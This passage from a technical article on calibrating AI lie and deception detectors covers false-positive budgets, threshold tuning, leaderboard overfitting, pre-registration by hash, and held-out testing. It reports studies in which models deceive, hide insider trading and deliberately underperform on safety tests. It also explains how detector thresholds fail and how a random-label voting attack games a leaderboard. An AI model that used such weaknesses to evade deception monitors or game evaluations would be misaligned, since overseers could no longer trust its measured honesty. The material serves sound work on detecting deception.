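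*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets from one that holds for a given calibration set. The average guarantee gives little reassurance to a company that has paid for one expensive dataset, because it may not hold for that dataset.

Halving the spread of the realised FPR takes about four times as many honest items, because the variance of the FPR is about α(1 − α)/(n + 2), as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration items are enough for most purposes. With a 1% budget, that still leaves a range of 0.5% to 1.7% for the realised FPR, which may be too wide if false positives have serious consequences.

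The test set adds its own noise. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact distribution of the rate observed on a finite batch of new items. Suppose the test has 200 honest replies, as Iris and Notus each seem to have had, and the builder calibrated on another 200 from the same source. The detector should flag two on average, but it will flag none about 25% of the time and five or more about 11% of the time. Five flags is an observed FPR of 2.5%, so that rate is weak evidence that the honest replies have changed.

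### Why 299 honest items

Some builders need to be confident that their detector's FPR is within the budget. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives a rule for this. "Neyman-Pearson" refers to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who studied how to minimize one kind of error while keeping the other below a fixed limit.

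Tong and colleagues first tested the obvious method, which is to choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of the negatives in a dataset. They simulated 1,000 datasets, drawing scores from the same two normal curves as in the running example. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the FPR over five parts of the data, did no better.

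Their remedy is to move the threshold up the ranking until a violation is unlikely. Consider the highest-scoring 1% of all honest items that the source could produce. If at least k of the calibration items belong to this top 1%, the k-th largest calibration score is high enough and the FPR is within the budget. The budget fails when fewer than k of them do. The probability of failure is therefore a binomial sum:

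P(FPR > α) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k − 1

The most cautious choice is k = 1, which uses the highest honest score as the threshold. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)ⁿ, the probability that no calibration item falls in the top 1%. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The builder therefore needs at least 299 honest items. With 298, even the highest score isn't a safe enough threshold. A 5% budget needs only 59 items for the same confidence.

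The table compares the plain quantile rule with the cautious rule for a 1% budget.

| Honest items | Plain rule: rank k | Middle 95% of realised FPRs | Chance of exceeding 1% | 95% confidence: rank k | Average FPR at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.1% to 2.8% | 40% | impossible | – |
| 299 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.4% | 42% | 1 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 46% | 5 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 49% | 84 | 0.84% |

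With the plain rule, a larger calibration set makes the FPR slightly more likely to exceed 1%, but makes the excess much smaller. The cautious rule leaves most of the budget unused when data are scarce. With 299 items, its average FPR is a third of the budget. In the running example, a threshold with that FPR would be 2.71 and would have a TPR of 0.24 instead of 0.37. A builder who can generate several thousand honest replies should do so, because the extra replies recover most of this loss.

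The 299 items must be separate from the data used to train the detector. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the confidence in the FPR does not require a minimum amount of training data, although too little will make the scores worse and reduce the TPR. The items must also be independent, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge. Ten replies to each of 30 questions make 300 items, but if the detector's scores depend mainly on the question, they may provide little more information than 30 independent items.

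The calculation also assumes that the builder fixed the budget in advance. If the builder chooses the budget after seeing results for many, the true confidence is lower than the formula implies. Bates and colleagues derive bounds that hold at every threshold simultaneously, which allow this kind of choice but give a somewhat lower TPR.

### Tied scores on a tight budget

Tied scores are a bigger problem when the false positive budget is small. Bista and colleagues compared three phishing detectors on public emails, all using models that are now dated. A fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, produced 1,176 distinct scores, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced 11 and GPT-4o produced 10.

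Each detector's threshold was set for a 1% false positive budget in two ways, by tuning it on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails and by applying the quantile rule to 2,000 separate legitimate emails.

| Detector | FPR, tuned threshold | TPR, tuned threshold | FPR, quantile rule | TPR, quantile rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
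| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Sampling error can't explain Claude's 4.0% FPR, because with 1,705 legitimate emails the realised FPR should vary by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A more likely explanation is that the 99th percentile fell within a large group of emails with the same score, so a detector that flags everything at or above that score flags the whole group. The quantile rule avoids this by flagging only emails that score above the 99th percentile, which in practice means moving the threshold up to the next score the judge uses.

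For GPT-4o, the next score up was so high that the detector missed nearly half of the phishing and spam. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary from run to run, a single run caught 28.5% of the positives under the quantile rule, while the mean of three runs caught 73%, both at an FPR of about 0.5%.

### What a budget costs in balanced accuracy

In the running example, a 1% false positive budget gives a TPR of Φ(2 − 2.33), or 0.37. Balanced accuracy is (0.37 + 0.99)/2 = 0.68, compared with 0.84 at the best threshold, and the whole difference of 0.16 is threshold loss.

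The loss depends on how well the detector separates lies from honest items. The next table gives the balanced accuracy for different distances between the means of the two curves. Both curves still have a standard deviation of 1.

| Distance between means | AUROC | Best threshold | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.691 | 0.541 | 0.605 | 0.645 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.841 | 0.681 | 0.794 | 0.832 |
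| 3 | 0.983 | 0.933 | 0.870 | 0.931 | 0.929 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.948 |

A 1% budget barely lowers balanced accuracy when the detector is excellent, but lowers it a great deal when the detector is mediocre. A 10% budget never lowers it by more than 0.05 in this table. An entrant who will be judged on balanced accuracy but has no lies to calibrate on should therefore choose a budget of 5% or 10%, not 1%. If the entrant has even a modest number of representative lies, choosing the threshold with the highest J on them is better still.

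A tight budget makes sense when positives are rare and someone has to review every flagged item. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. At an FPR of 1%, about 500 legitimate emails reach the analysts daily, and at 1.5% about 750 do. The higher FPR lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.0025, so a team that looked only at balanced accuracy would hardly notice the increase.

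The same trade-off appears in the running example if 100 of 10,000 replies are lies. At the threshold of 1.0, which maximises balanced accuracy, reviewers would read 1,655 flagged replies to find 84 lies. At 2.33, they would read 136 to find 37. The higher threshold catches fewer than half as many lies, but a small team may not have time to read 1,655 replies.

A false positive budget also implies a relative weight for the two kinds of mistake, just as maximising J does. At a score of 2.33, the density of lies is 14 times that of honest replies. If half of the replies are lies, this threshold is best for someone who thinks a false positive does 14 times as much harm as catching a lie does good. If 1% are lies, it is best for someone who would accept seven false positives to catch one more lie. The second weighting is easier to defend for a monitor, while the first is strange for an entrant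 in a balanced competition, where both mistakes count equally.

Researchers sometimes set a threshold for one aim and report a measure suited to the other. Cooney and colleagues set thresholds for their two probes and their output-probability classifier so that each flagged 1% of replies to Alpaca, another public set of ordinary instructions, and then reported balanced accuracy. This is a reasonable way to imitate a monitor, but the strict threshold may account for part of the shortfall in these detectors' balanced accuracy, including on models trained to lie.

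### Pooled tokens in the 2025 deception probes

A false positive budget fails even on familiar data if the builder computes calibration scores differently from test scores. The best-documented case in lie detection involves a much-cited 2025 result.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other consisted of simple role-plays. They tested the probes in settings where Llama behaves deceptively, such as playing a dishonest car salesman, hiding its use of insider tips while acting as a trading bot, and deliberately underperforming on a safety test. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR on chat unrelated to deception, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive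 responses.

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the method and could reproduce the reported performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the method as described and the released code. The probe scores every token (a word or piece of a word), and the detector judges a response by its mean token score. The threshold should therefore be the 99th percentile of the calibration responses' mean scores. The released code instead pooled the token scores from all the calibration responses and took the 99th percentile of that pool. When Cooney and colleagues calibrated on the means, the TPR on the Roleplaying data fell from 96% to 73.2%.

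If nothing else changed, a lower TPR on the same responses means the corrected threshold is higher. The original threshold must then have flagged more than 1% of the ordinary chat responses, so 96% was not the TPR at a 1% FPR.

The direction of the error is surprising because averaging smooths out extreme values, so the 99th percentile of single tokens would normally lie above the 99th percentile of the means. The released code would then have set the threshold too high, and correcting it would have raised the TPR. Cooney and colleagues don't explain why the opposite happened.

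One possible reason is that pooling gives long responses more weight. Suppose a calibration set has 950 responses of 200 tokens each and 50 of five tokens each. Token scores in the long responses are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, while every token in the short ones scores 3. The short responses supply about 0.1% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pool is about 2.4. The mean scores of the long responses are all far below that, but all 50 short responses exceed it, so the FPR is 5% instead of 1%. Without the short responses, the threshold would be 2.3 and would flag almost nothing. Pooling can therefore raise or lower the FPR, depending on how length and score are related.

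Cooney and colleagues give a corrected figure only for the Roleplaying data, so the correction's effect on the insider-trading and underperformance results is unclear. The discrepancy doesn't affect the AUROCs. Cooney and colleagues also report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable, and that small changes, such as reading a different layer of the model, caused large swings in the TPR.

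The original team does not appear to have replied publicly. Cooney and colleagues thank one of its members, Bilal Chughtai, for discussions and feedback, but don't say whether he accepts the correction. The paper's ICML conference page gives the original 95% to 99% without a correction.

Even a correctly calculated threshold limits the false positive rate to 1% only on ordinary chat. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception when the model does not intend to deceive. Honest replies about fraud or lying may therefore exceed the threshold far more than 1% of the time.

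A false positive budget is meaningful only if the builder scores each calibration item exactly as the detector will score the test items. The tokens, the way of combining them, the prompt and the number of runs must all be the same. Cooney and colleagues, for example, used a probe that reads the suspect model's answer to the question "did you lie?" They also asked the model that question after every Alpaca reply, so that the calibration scores came from the same point in the conversation as the test scores.

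After setting the threshold, the builder can catch most mismatches between the calibration code and the detector by running the complete detector on the calibration items and counting how many it flags. With 1,000 honest replies, a 1% budget and few ties, it should flag about ten. If it flags 50, or none, the calibration code and the detector are probably computing different scores.

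## Fixing the threshold before the test is scored

A builder who has the test labels can try every threshold on the test data and report the highest balanced accuracy. That figure is too high because the search partly fits chance patterns in the sample. It is also of little use to anyone running the detector, since they won't have labels for the transcripts they need to classify.

### What a useless detector scores after tuning

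The size of the error is easiest to see with a detector that assigns random scores, whose balanced accuracy at any fixed threshold averages 0.5. Suppose the test holds n lies and n honest replies. We sort them from highest score to lowest and keep a running count, adding one for each lie and subtracting one for each honest reply. The count at any point, divided by n, equals J for a threshold placed there. The count starts and ends at zero and varies randomly in between. If we choose the threshold that does best on this test, the J we report is the highest count divided by n.

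Every ordering of the items is equally likely. The chance that the count reaches k or more is

C(2n, n + k) / C(2n, n),

because each ordering that reaches k can be reflected, from the moment it first gets there, into a path that ends at 2k, and C(2n, n + k) paths do so. Adding up these chances for every k from 1 to n gives the average of the highest J:

mean best J = (4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1) / (2n)

When a useless detector's threshold is tuned on a test set of 200 lies and 200 honest replies, the largest gap between its true and false positive rates averages 0.060, so its balanced accuracy averages 0.530. With 50 of each, its balanced accuracy averages 0.558. It reaches 0.55 or better about one time in seven with the larger sample, and 0.60 or better about as often with the smaller one.

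The highest J is the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures how far one sample lies above another. For a useless detector and large classes of sizes m and n, its mean is about 0.627 × √(1/m + 1/n), so the smaller class contributes most of the noise. On the hidden Aletheia's Quest dataset with 26 lies in 172 rows, a useless detector with its threshold tuned on the labels would average a balanced accuracy of about 0.56, roughly the same as with 50 rows in each class.

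If the builder can also reverse the detector after seeing the labels, so that low scores count as lies, the averages rise to about 0.54 and 0.58. Reversing is tempting with probes because they often rank honest replies above lies on unfamiliar data. The builder therefore has to decide in advance whether high or low scores count as lies, as well as where to set the threshold.

### The inflation for a detector that works

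Tuning inflates a good detector's result less, but still inflates it. In the running example, no threshold has a true balanced accuracy above 0.841. The table shows what happens on average when the builder tunes on the test labels. It uses the same large-sample approximation as the earlier figures for the highest-J threshold.

| Items in each class | Balanced accuracy reported | True balanced accuracy of the chosen threshold |
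|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 0.87 | about 0.83 |
| 200 | about 0.85 | about 0.84 |

The reported figure is higher than any threshold could achieve on new data, and the threshold that produced it is slightly worse than the best one.

In *Bias in Sensitivity and Specificity Caused by Data-Driven Selection of Optimal Cutoff Values*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated medical studies that chose a cut-off by maximising J and then reported the test's accuracy on the same patients. When the actual TPR and true negative rate were both 84%, as they are at the best threshold in the running example, studies of 40 patients reported about 90% for each, and studies of 200 patients reported about 86%. Assuming a particular distribution or smoothing the ROC curve reduced the bias.

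AUROC avoids this bias because it involves no threshold, but any other choice a builder makes after seeing the labels can still bias it. In Qwen2.5-72B, Al Zami and colleagues had decided in advance to read their persona direction at the middle layer, where its mean AUROC on datasets other than the one used to fit its sign and scale was 0.453. A sweep over 16 depths then found a layer where the mean was 0.852. They correctly label that result post hoc and keep 0.453 as the result for the model. The layer found by the sweep may be better, but testing that would take fresh data.

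Builders can compute the best threshold on the test data as long as they report the result as the best balanced accuracy that any threshold reached on these items. That figure is useful for diagnosis and is needed to calculate threshold loss. The same condition applies to thresholds set using only some of the test labels. For example, Al Zami and colleagues report how many lies each of six detectors catches at a threshold that flags 1% of a dataset's honest answers. Identifying the honest answers requires the test labels, so no user could have applied these thresholds. The result is still informative because, even with this help, none of the six detectors caught half of the lies on any of the four models.

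### Looking at test scores without labels

A detector can also adapt to the test without seeing any labels, by scoring the whole batch and then setting its threshold from those scores, for instance by flagging the top half. A program that receives a dataset of 400 transcripts at once can do this in one line of code.

Flagging the top half can work very well. If Iris was evenly split, and the scores of the organisers' baseline probe on Qwen followed two normal curves with equal spreads, flagging the top half would have raised the probe's balanced accuracy there from 0.635 to about 0.88. The gain would come from knowing that half of the replies were lies, not from any improvement in the probe's ability to detect them.

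The rule does badly when that guess is wrong. The table compares it with a fixed threshold of 1.0 in the running example.

| Test data | Fixed threshold | Top half flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% lies, scores unchanged | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 50% lies, all scores 1 higher | 0.739 | 0.841 |
| 75% lies, scores unchanged | 0.841 | 0.798 |
| 10% lies, scores unchanged | 0.841 | 0.761 |
| 10% lies, all scores 1 higher | 0.739 | 0.761 |

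In the last row, where all the scores have shifted by a full standard deviation, flagging the top half beats a fixed threshold even when the guess about prevalence is badly wrong. A builder who expects large shifts and a roughly even split between classes could reasonably prefer to flag the top half.

In deployment, however, when lies are rare, nearly every reply that the rule flags is honest. The rule also makes the verdict on a reply depend on the other replies in its batch. A reply that scores 1.2 might be flagged among ordinary answers but cleared among blatant lies, and a reply that arrives alone can't be ranked.

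Some builders look for a gap in the scores so they don't have to guess the prevalence, but this assumes that lies and honest replies form two humps. When two equal normal curves are combined, a dip appears between them only if they are more than two standard deviations apart. In the running example with half lies, the combined curve has a single flat top and no dip.

Setting a threshold from unlabelled test scores is legitimate if the rules allow it, the detector receives its items in batches in actual use, and the builder has a reason for the assumed prevalence that doesn't come from the test labels. An organiser's announcement that half of every dataset is lies would count as such a reason. So would a review team's fixed capacity. A team that can read 50 replies a day may take the 50 highest-scoring replies, although this is better described as a ranking than as a judgement that all 50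 are lies.

The result should then be reported as the balanced accuracy of a batch rule, together with the prevalence it assumes. A threshold can be described as fixed in advance only if it was set from development data and would have been the same whatever the test contained. Organisers who want every entry to meet that standard can pass transcripts to the detector one at a time and prevent it from storing anything between them.

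### Learning the labels from a leaderboard

Entrants who never see the test labels can still learn about them from their scores. In Aletheia's Quest, as EleutherAI describes it, teams could submit every 30 minutes during the main phase, which allows 48 submissions a day. A team could submit the same detector with nine different thresholds and know within an afternoon which one did best on Iris and Notus. The team would then be tuning on test labels, though more slowly than if it could see them. Once feedback from a validation set has influenced a detector, that set is part of the development data.

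More patient use of the feedback can do far more damage. Suppose an entrant ignores the transcripts and submits random labels, tied only to each row's position in the file. Some submissions will score slightly above 0.5 by luck and others slightly below. The entrant keeps the first group, reverses the second, and then lets all of them vote on each row. After k submissions on n rows, with equal numbers of lies and honest replies, the vote has a balanced accuracy of about

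Φ(√(2k / πn)).

With 400 rows and one week of submissions at the maximum rate, k is 336 and the leaderboard score would be about 0.77. If the leaderboard averaged six such sets, as in the results EleutherAI published for two datasets and three model families, the score would be about 0.62. The same entry would score 0.5 on the hidden test.

Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed this kind of attack in *The Ladder*. They pointed out that the usual statistical guarantee for a test set assumes that the detectors were chosen without reference to earlier scores. If so, the largest error among k detectors grows only with the square root of log k. When each submission can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow with the square root of k, as in the voting attack.

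Their remedy, the Ladder mechanism, limits what the leaderboard reveals. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by more than a set step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. A random submission in the voting attack almost never clears the step, so the attacker learns nothing about which ones to reverse. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the error in the best score shown is at most of the order of

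(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. The number of submissions now hardly matters.

This guarantee is weak for tests as small as those in lie detection. For 336 submissions on 400 rows, the expression is 0.31 before any constant multiplies it, which is larger than most differences between detectors. The mechanism may work much better in practice than the bound suggests, but an organiser with a few hundred rows gets more certain protection from a second test that returns no feedback. Cadenza Labs used such a test for the final ranking.

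Honest entrants keep changes that raise the score and drop those that lower it, which exploits the same feedback as submitting random labels, but less efficiently. EleutherAI's balanced accuracy rose from 0.71 in the first week to 0.87 at the end of the second, after 26 submissions. If those had been 26 unrelated detectors of equal merit, the luckiest would have scored only about 0.015 above their true level, averaged over six sets of 400. The voting attack with 26 submissions would have gained about 0.03. Nearly all of the rise must therefore have been real improvement on these two datasets, though not necessarily on others.

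Small differences near the top are less reliable. A mean AUROC of 0.945 would vary from one sample of transcripts to the next with a standard deviation of about 0.005. The difference between two entries is steadier when both are scored on the same transcripts, because they share some of the sampling error. But EleutherAI also distrusted small differences because its team found that two submissions a few thousandths apart on the leaderboard could behave very differently on a kind of deception that was new to both.

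EleutherAI responded by building its own broader test, the gauntlet, with 6,168 transcripts from 28 sources, including factual lies, secret keeping, denials of knowledge, deliberate underperformance and concealment by agents. The team also decided in advance what hypothesis most of its leaderboard submissions would test, so a submission could be useful without improving its rank. Both practices are sensible, but the gauntlet can become less reliable with repeated use, just as a leaderboard can. The team produced around 290 detector modules and could compare them on the gauntlet without limit.

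### The hidden test in Aletheia's Quest

On the last day of the competition, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI on both leaderboards. EleutherAI reports that SAIN's final AUROC was roughly 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track, compared with its own 0.945 and 0.926. These scores were on Iris and Notus and did not decide the prizes.

The hidden test was harder. Al Zami and colleagues recomputed the standings of the 30 published white-box entries on eight of the ten datasets, leaving out two on which they could not run their own detectors. On these eight, the best entry had a mean AUROC of 0.868. They describe the track's winner as a detector that scores the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript, but they do not name the team.

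The hidden datasets contained different kinds of lies, so the drop from 0.97 to 0.868 does not show that tuning to the leaderboard hurt performance. EleutherAI had seen a gap of that size between the two validation sets, where one of its second-week submissions had an AUROC of 0.985 on Iris and 0.871 on Notus. No entry scored above 0.610 on Blood on the Clocktower, so the overall winner's mean on the other seven datasets must have been at least 0.905. That game alone therefore accounts for more than a third of the apparent drop.

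The organisers could have measured the effect of leaderboard tuning separately by holding back some rows from the same sources as Iris and Notus. If a detector did worse on those rows than on the leaderboard rows, it would have been fitted to the leaderboard's particular transcripts. Equal scores on both, with lower scores on the eight hidden datasets, would mean it had failed to generalise to new kinds of lie.

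Picking the best entry for each of the eight datasets after seeing the hidden results gives an average of 0.901, compared with 0.868 for the best single entry. Some of the 0.033 difference reflects real specialisation and some is luck. Nobody could have achieved this gain without knowing the results, so reporting 0.901 would be the same mistake as tuning a threshold on the test labels.

The final ranking used AUROC, so a badly set threshold didn't lower any entrant's rank. A team that wants readers to trust its balanced accuracy on the hidden test has to show separately that it didn't adjust the threshold.

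### Proving that the threshold was fixed

The simplest way to prove that the threshold was fixed in advance is to give the complete detector to someone else before the test. Cadenza Labs announced rules under which each team would submit a single notebook and the organisers would run it on the hidden data. Entrants could not change the threshold after the deadline on 26 July. The rules also made all submissions public under an open licence, so readers can check whether a notebook uses a fixed threshold or sets it from the batch.

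A builder without an organiser can use a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, to show that they fixed the threshold in advance. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. The builder saves the detector and its threshold in a file and publishes the file's hash before the test labels become available. When the builder later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. Changing the threshold from 0.61 to 0.62 would produce a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

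Team JSR published the SHA-256 hash of the frozen file containing its probe and threshold, and says it keeps the file unchanged so the organisers can verify it. Freezing only the threshold would not have been enough, because changing the standardisation later would have made the same threshold flag different replies.

Even this file doesn't contain the whole detector. Team JSR's probe reads layer 23 of Qwen 3.5 9B, the small trusted judge, and compares the average activation over the last 16 tokens with the average over the last 24. The code that extracts those features is in a second file, and the published hash covers only the first file. A builder who wants a complete record should hash an archive that also contains the code, the prompts, the exact version of each model and the settings for any random choices.

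A hash also doesn't show when it was made. If it appears only in a repository that the builder controls, the builder could replace both the hash and the file after the test, so an organiser, a journal or a public archive should hold a dated copy of the hash. The builder should publish only one hash for each planned test, or say how many there are and which is the main one. Otherwise the builder could publish hashes for ten thresholds and later reveal only the file that did best.

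Researchers can freeze the analysis plan as well as the detector. Before reading any row of the hidden test, Al Zami and colleagues used a hash to freeze a protocol that named one main detector and one transcript format, which left out the suspect model's reasoning. That detector had a mean AUROC of 0.657 and would have come 16th of the 30 entries. A variant listed in the protocol as secondary used the same detector with the reasoning included, and it reached 0.758 and would have come seventh. One of the detector's two components, used alone with the reasoning included, reached 0.799 and would have come third.

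The protocol lets readers tell whether third place was a prediction or the best of many attempts. The 16th place is therefore the main result, and the third place is a promising idea for the next test. Al Zami and colleagues also disclose two departures from their plan. They accepted one fine-tuned model although it had failed a planned check on development data. They also began shortening long game transcripts as soon as one proved too large for the server, although they had planned to shorten each only after it failed. Because these departures are disclosed, readers can judge how much they matter, which they could not do if a threshold had been moved without disclosure.

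## Testing whether a threshold holds on unfamiliar data

Freezing a threshold before the test prevents anyone from tuning it on the test labels, but the threshold may still be wrong for the new data. It can be badly wrong even when the detector ranks the new items as well as the old ones.

### How a shift in scores breaks a threshold

All the scores on a new dataset may be higher or lower than before, perhaps because the replies are longer or come from a different model. If the scores for lies and honest replies shift by the same amount, AUROC stays the same but balanced accuracy falls, as the opening section showed. The table shows how far it falls in the running example as the shift grows, with the threshold kept at 1.0.

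| Shift of all scores | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.739 | 0.921 |
| 0 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.921 |
| +0.5 | 0.933 | 0.309 | 0.812 | 0.921 |
| +1 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.921 |
| +2 | 0.999 | 0.841 | 0.579 | 0.921 |

Shifting the scores by half a standard deviation lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.03, but shifting them by two standard deviations lowers it by 0.26 and leaves the detector not much better than guessing. Downward shifts lower it as much as upward ones, but they cause missed lies instead of false positives. Stretching the scores has a similar effect. If a new model's activations were twice as large, a probe's scores would all double, AUROC would not change, and the old threshold would give a balanced accuracy of 0.812.

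Balanced accuracy can also hide a shift in the scores. At the 1% budget's threshold of 2.33, adding 1 to every score raises the FPR from 1% to 9.2%, but it also raises the TPR from 0.37 to 0.75, so balanced accuracy improves from 0.68 to 0.83. A team that tracked only balanced accuracy would think the detector had improved, while its reviewers received nine times as many false alarms. The builder therefore needs to check the TPR and FPR separately on every new dataset.

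### Rehearsing with held-out datasets

The builder cannot measure the shift on an undisclosed test, but can measure how well a threshold survives the move from some development datasets to another. The procedure is leave-one-dataset-out testing:

1. Set aside every item of one development dataset.
2. Train the detector and choose its threshold on the remaining datasets, using the same rule as for the final detector.
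3. Score the held-out dataset and record the FPR, TPR, balanced accuracy and AUROC.
4. Calculate the threshold loss on that dataset.
5. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn.

In the three example datasets from the section on maximising balanced accuracy, scores follow the two curves of the running example, raised by 0 in A, 0.5 in B and 2 in C. The same detector scores all three, and the builder chooses the threshold for each dataset to maximise the average balanced accuracy on the other two.

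| Held out | Threshold from the other two | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.25 | 0.401 | 0.012 | 0.695 | 0.147 |
| B | 2.00 | 0.691 | 0.067 | 0.812 | 0.029 |
| C | 1.25 | 0.997 | 0.773 | 0.612 | 0.230 |

The average is 0.706. A builder who chose one threshold on all three datasets and then averaged its results on the same three would have reported 0.770. The rehearsal gives a more realistic figure, and the spread of its results is at least as useful as the average, because a new dataset might come out like B or like C.

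The builder can use the last column to decide what to repair. A large threshold loss with a good AUROC means the threshold needs adjusting. If the AUROC is poor and the threshold loss is small, moving the threshold won't help. On small datasets, chance inflates the best balanced accuracy, so a threshold loss of 0.02 or 0.03 on a hundred items may not indicate a problem with the threshold.

Holding out a development dataset tests a threshold on unfamiliar data only to the extent that the dataset differs from those left in training. EleutherAI lists sample lies from 23 development datasets for Aletheia's Quest, and labels 21 of the datasets as terse factual lies and the other two as theatrical. Holding out one of the 21 would leave 20 very similar ones in training. When datasets are this similar, the builder should hold out the whole group at once.

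*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much training on similar data raises the held-out accuracy of probes that detect malicious prompts. Accuracy on two collections of plainly harmful requests was 71.1% when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% with both collections held out together, because training on one had helped the probe classify the other.

In each round, builders also have to make their other choices, such as which layer of the model to use, using only the datasets that aren't held out. If they try ten layers and keep the one with the best held-out results, those results will be too high, just as they would be if the builders had tuned the threshold on the test data. This process can take a long time because every round trains a new detector. A round takes minutes with a simple probe, but with a large fine-tuned judge, builders may only be able to run four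 or five rounds, each holding out a group of datasets.

### Malicious-prompt detectors on new datasets

Fomin's main experiment used 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. The detector was a logistic regression, which converted a weighted sum of Llama-3.1-8B's activations into a probability. AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together so that each dataset appears in both the training and test portions. It was 0.912 with whole datasets held out. The gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165 across the four models he tested.

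The most likely reason is that the probe partly learned to recognise the datasets. Another classifier, given the same activations, could tell which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. After Fomin merged two similar collections, six of the 17 remaining datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognising the dataset often gave the right answer. That shortcut doesn't work on a new dataset. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts explain the whole gap, because removing the most obvious ones hardly changed the results.

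The held-out results at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 say more about thresholds than the AUROCs do. Fomin had weighted the two classes equally in training, so 0.5 is the natural cut-off for balanced accuracy. On the five benign datasets, the FPR was:

| Benign dataset, held out | FPR at 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Dolly (curated instructions) | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 2.0% |
| SoftAge (prompt engineering) | 4.9% |
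| 10k Prompts (mixed prompts) | 7.6% |
| Enron (company emails) | 17.4% |

The false positive rate on Enron is more than 40 times the rate on Dolly. On the six entirely malicious datasets, the true positive rate ranged from 43% to 99%. Balanced accuracy would be about 0.99 on a test combining the easiest malicious and benign datasets, and about 0.63 on one combining the hardest. Each dataset was tested with a slightly different probe, trained without that dataset, but the probes shared most of their training data, so differences between them are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

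Only a dataset with both classes can show whether errors come from the ranking or the threshold. Across the six datasets with both, AUROC, which measures the ranking, ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

Fomin also reports that the best threshold for a dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Prevalence may explain part of this range, because his best thresholds appear to maximise F1, which combines the TPR with the share of flagged items that are really malicious and so depends on prevalence. One of the two datasets with a best threshold of 0.01 is 95% malicious. Flagging everything there gives an F1 of 0.98, so a very low threshold would be best even for a poor detector whose scores had not moved. The other is 37% malicious, and using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 8 points, which is better evidence of a shift. At the top of the range, using 0.5 instead of 0.73 lowered F1 by less than 1 point. Thresholds that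 are far apart can perform almost equally well, so the rehearsal should record the loss in performance as well as the thresholds.

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making detectors generalise, including reweighting the datasets and removing the directions that best identify each dataset. The methods changed accuracy on held-out datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points, though he doesn't claim to have tuned them exhaustively.

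### When the ranking fails too

Lie detectors can fail the same kind of test more severely. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled replies from open models in 12 settings that encourage lying. In some settings the model denied an ability it had, and in others it agreed with a user's mistake or invented a reason for its answer. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half.

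AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training. It stopped at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, and longer training didn't help. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on models denying one ability also worked on models playing chess badly on purpose, since both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie hardly ever caught deliberate underperformance.

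Hopkins and colleagues report no thresholds, so we can't tell from their results how far the scores shifted. But the AUROCs do limit how well any threshold could work. If the scores followed two normal curves with equal spreads, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of 0.88 at an AUROC of 0.95. At the AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 for the new lie types, it would give only 0.64 to 0.68, so the detector would still be weak.

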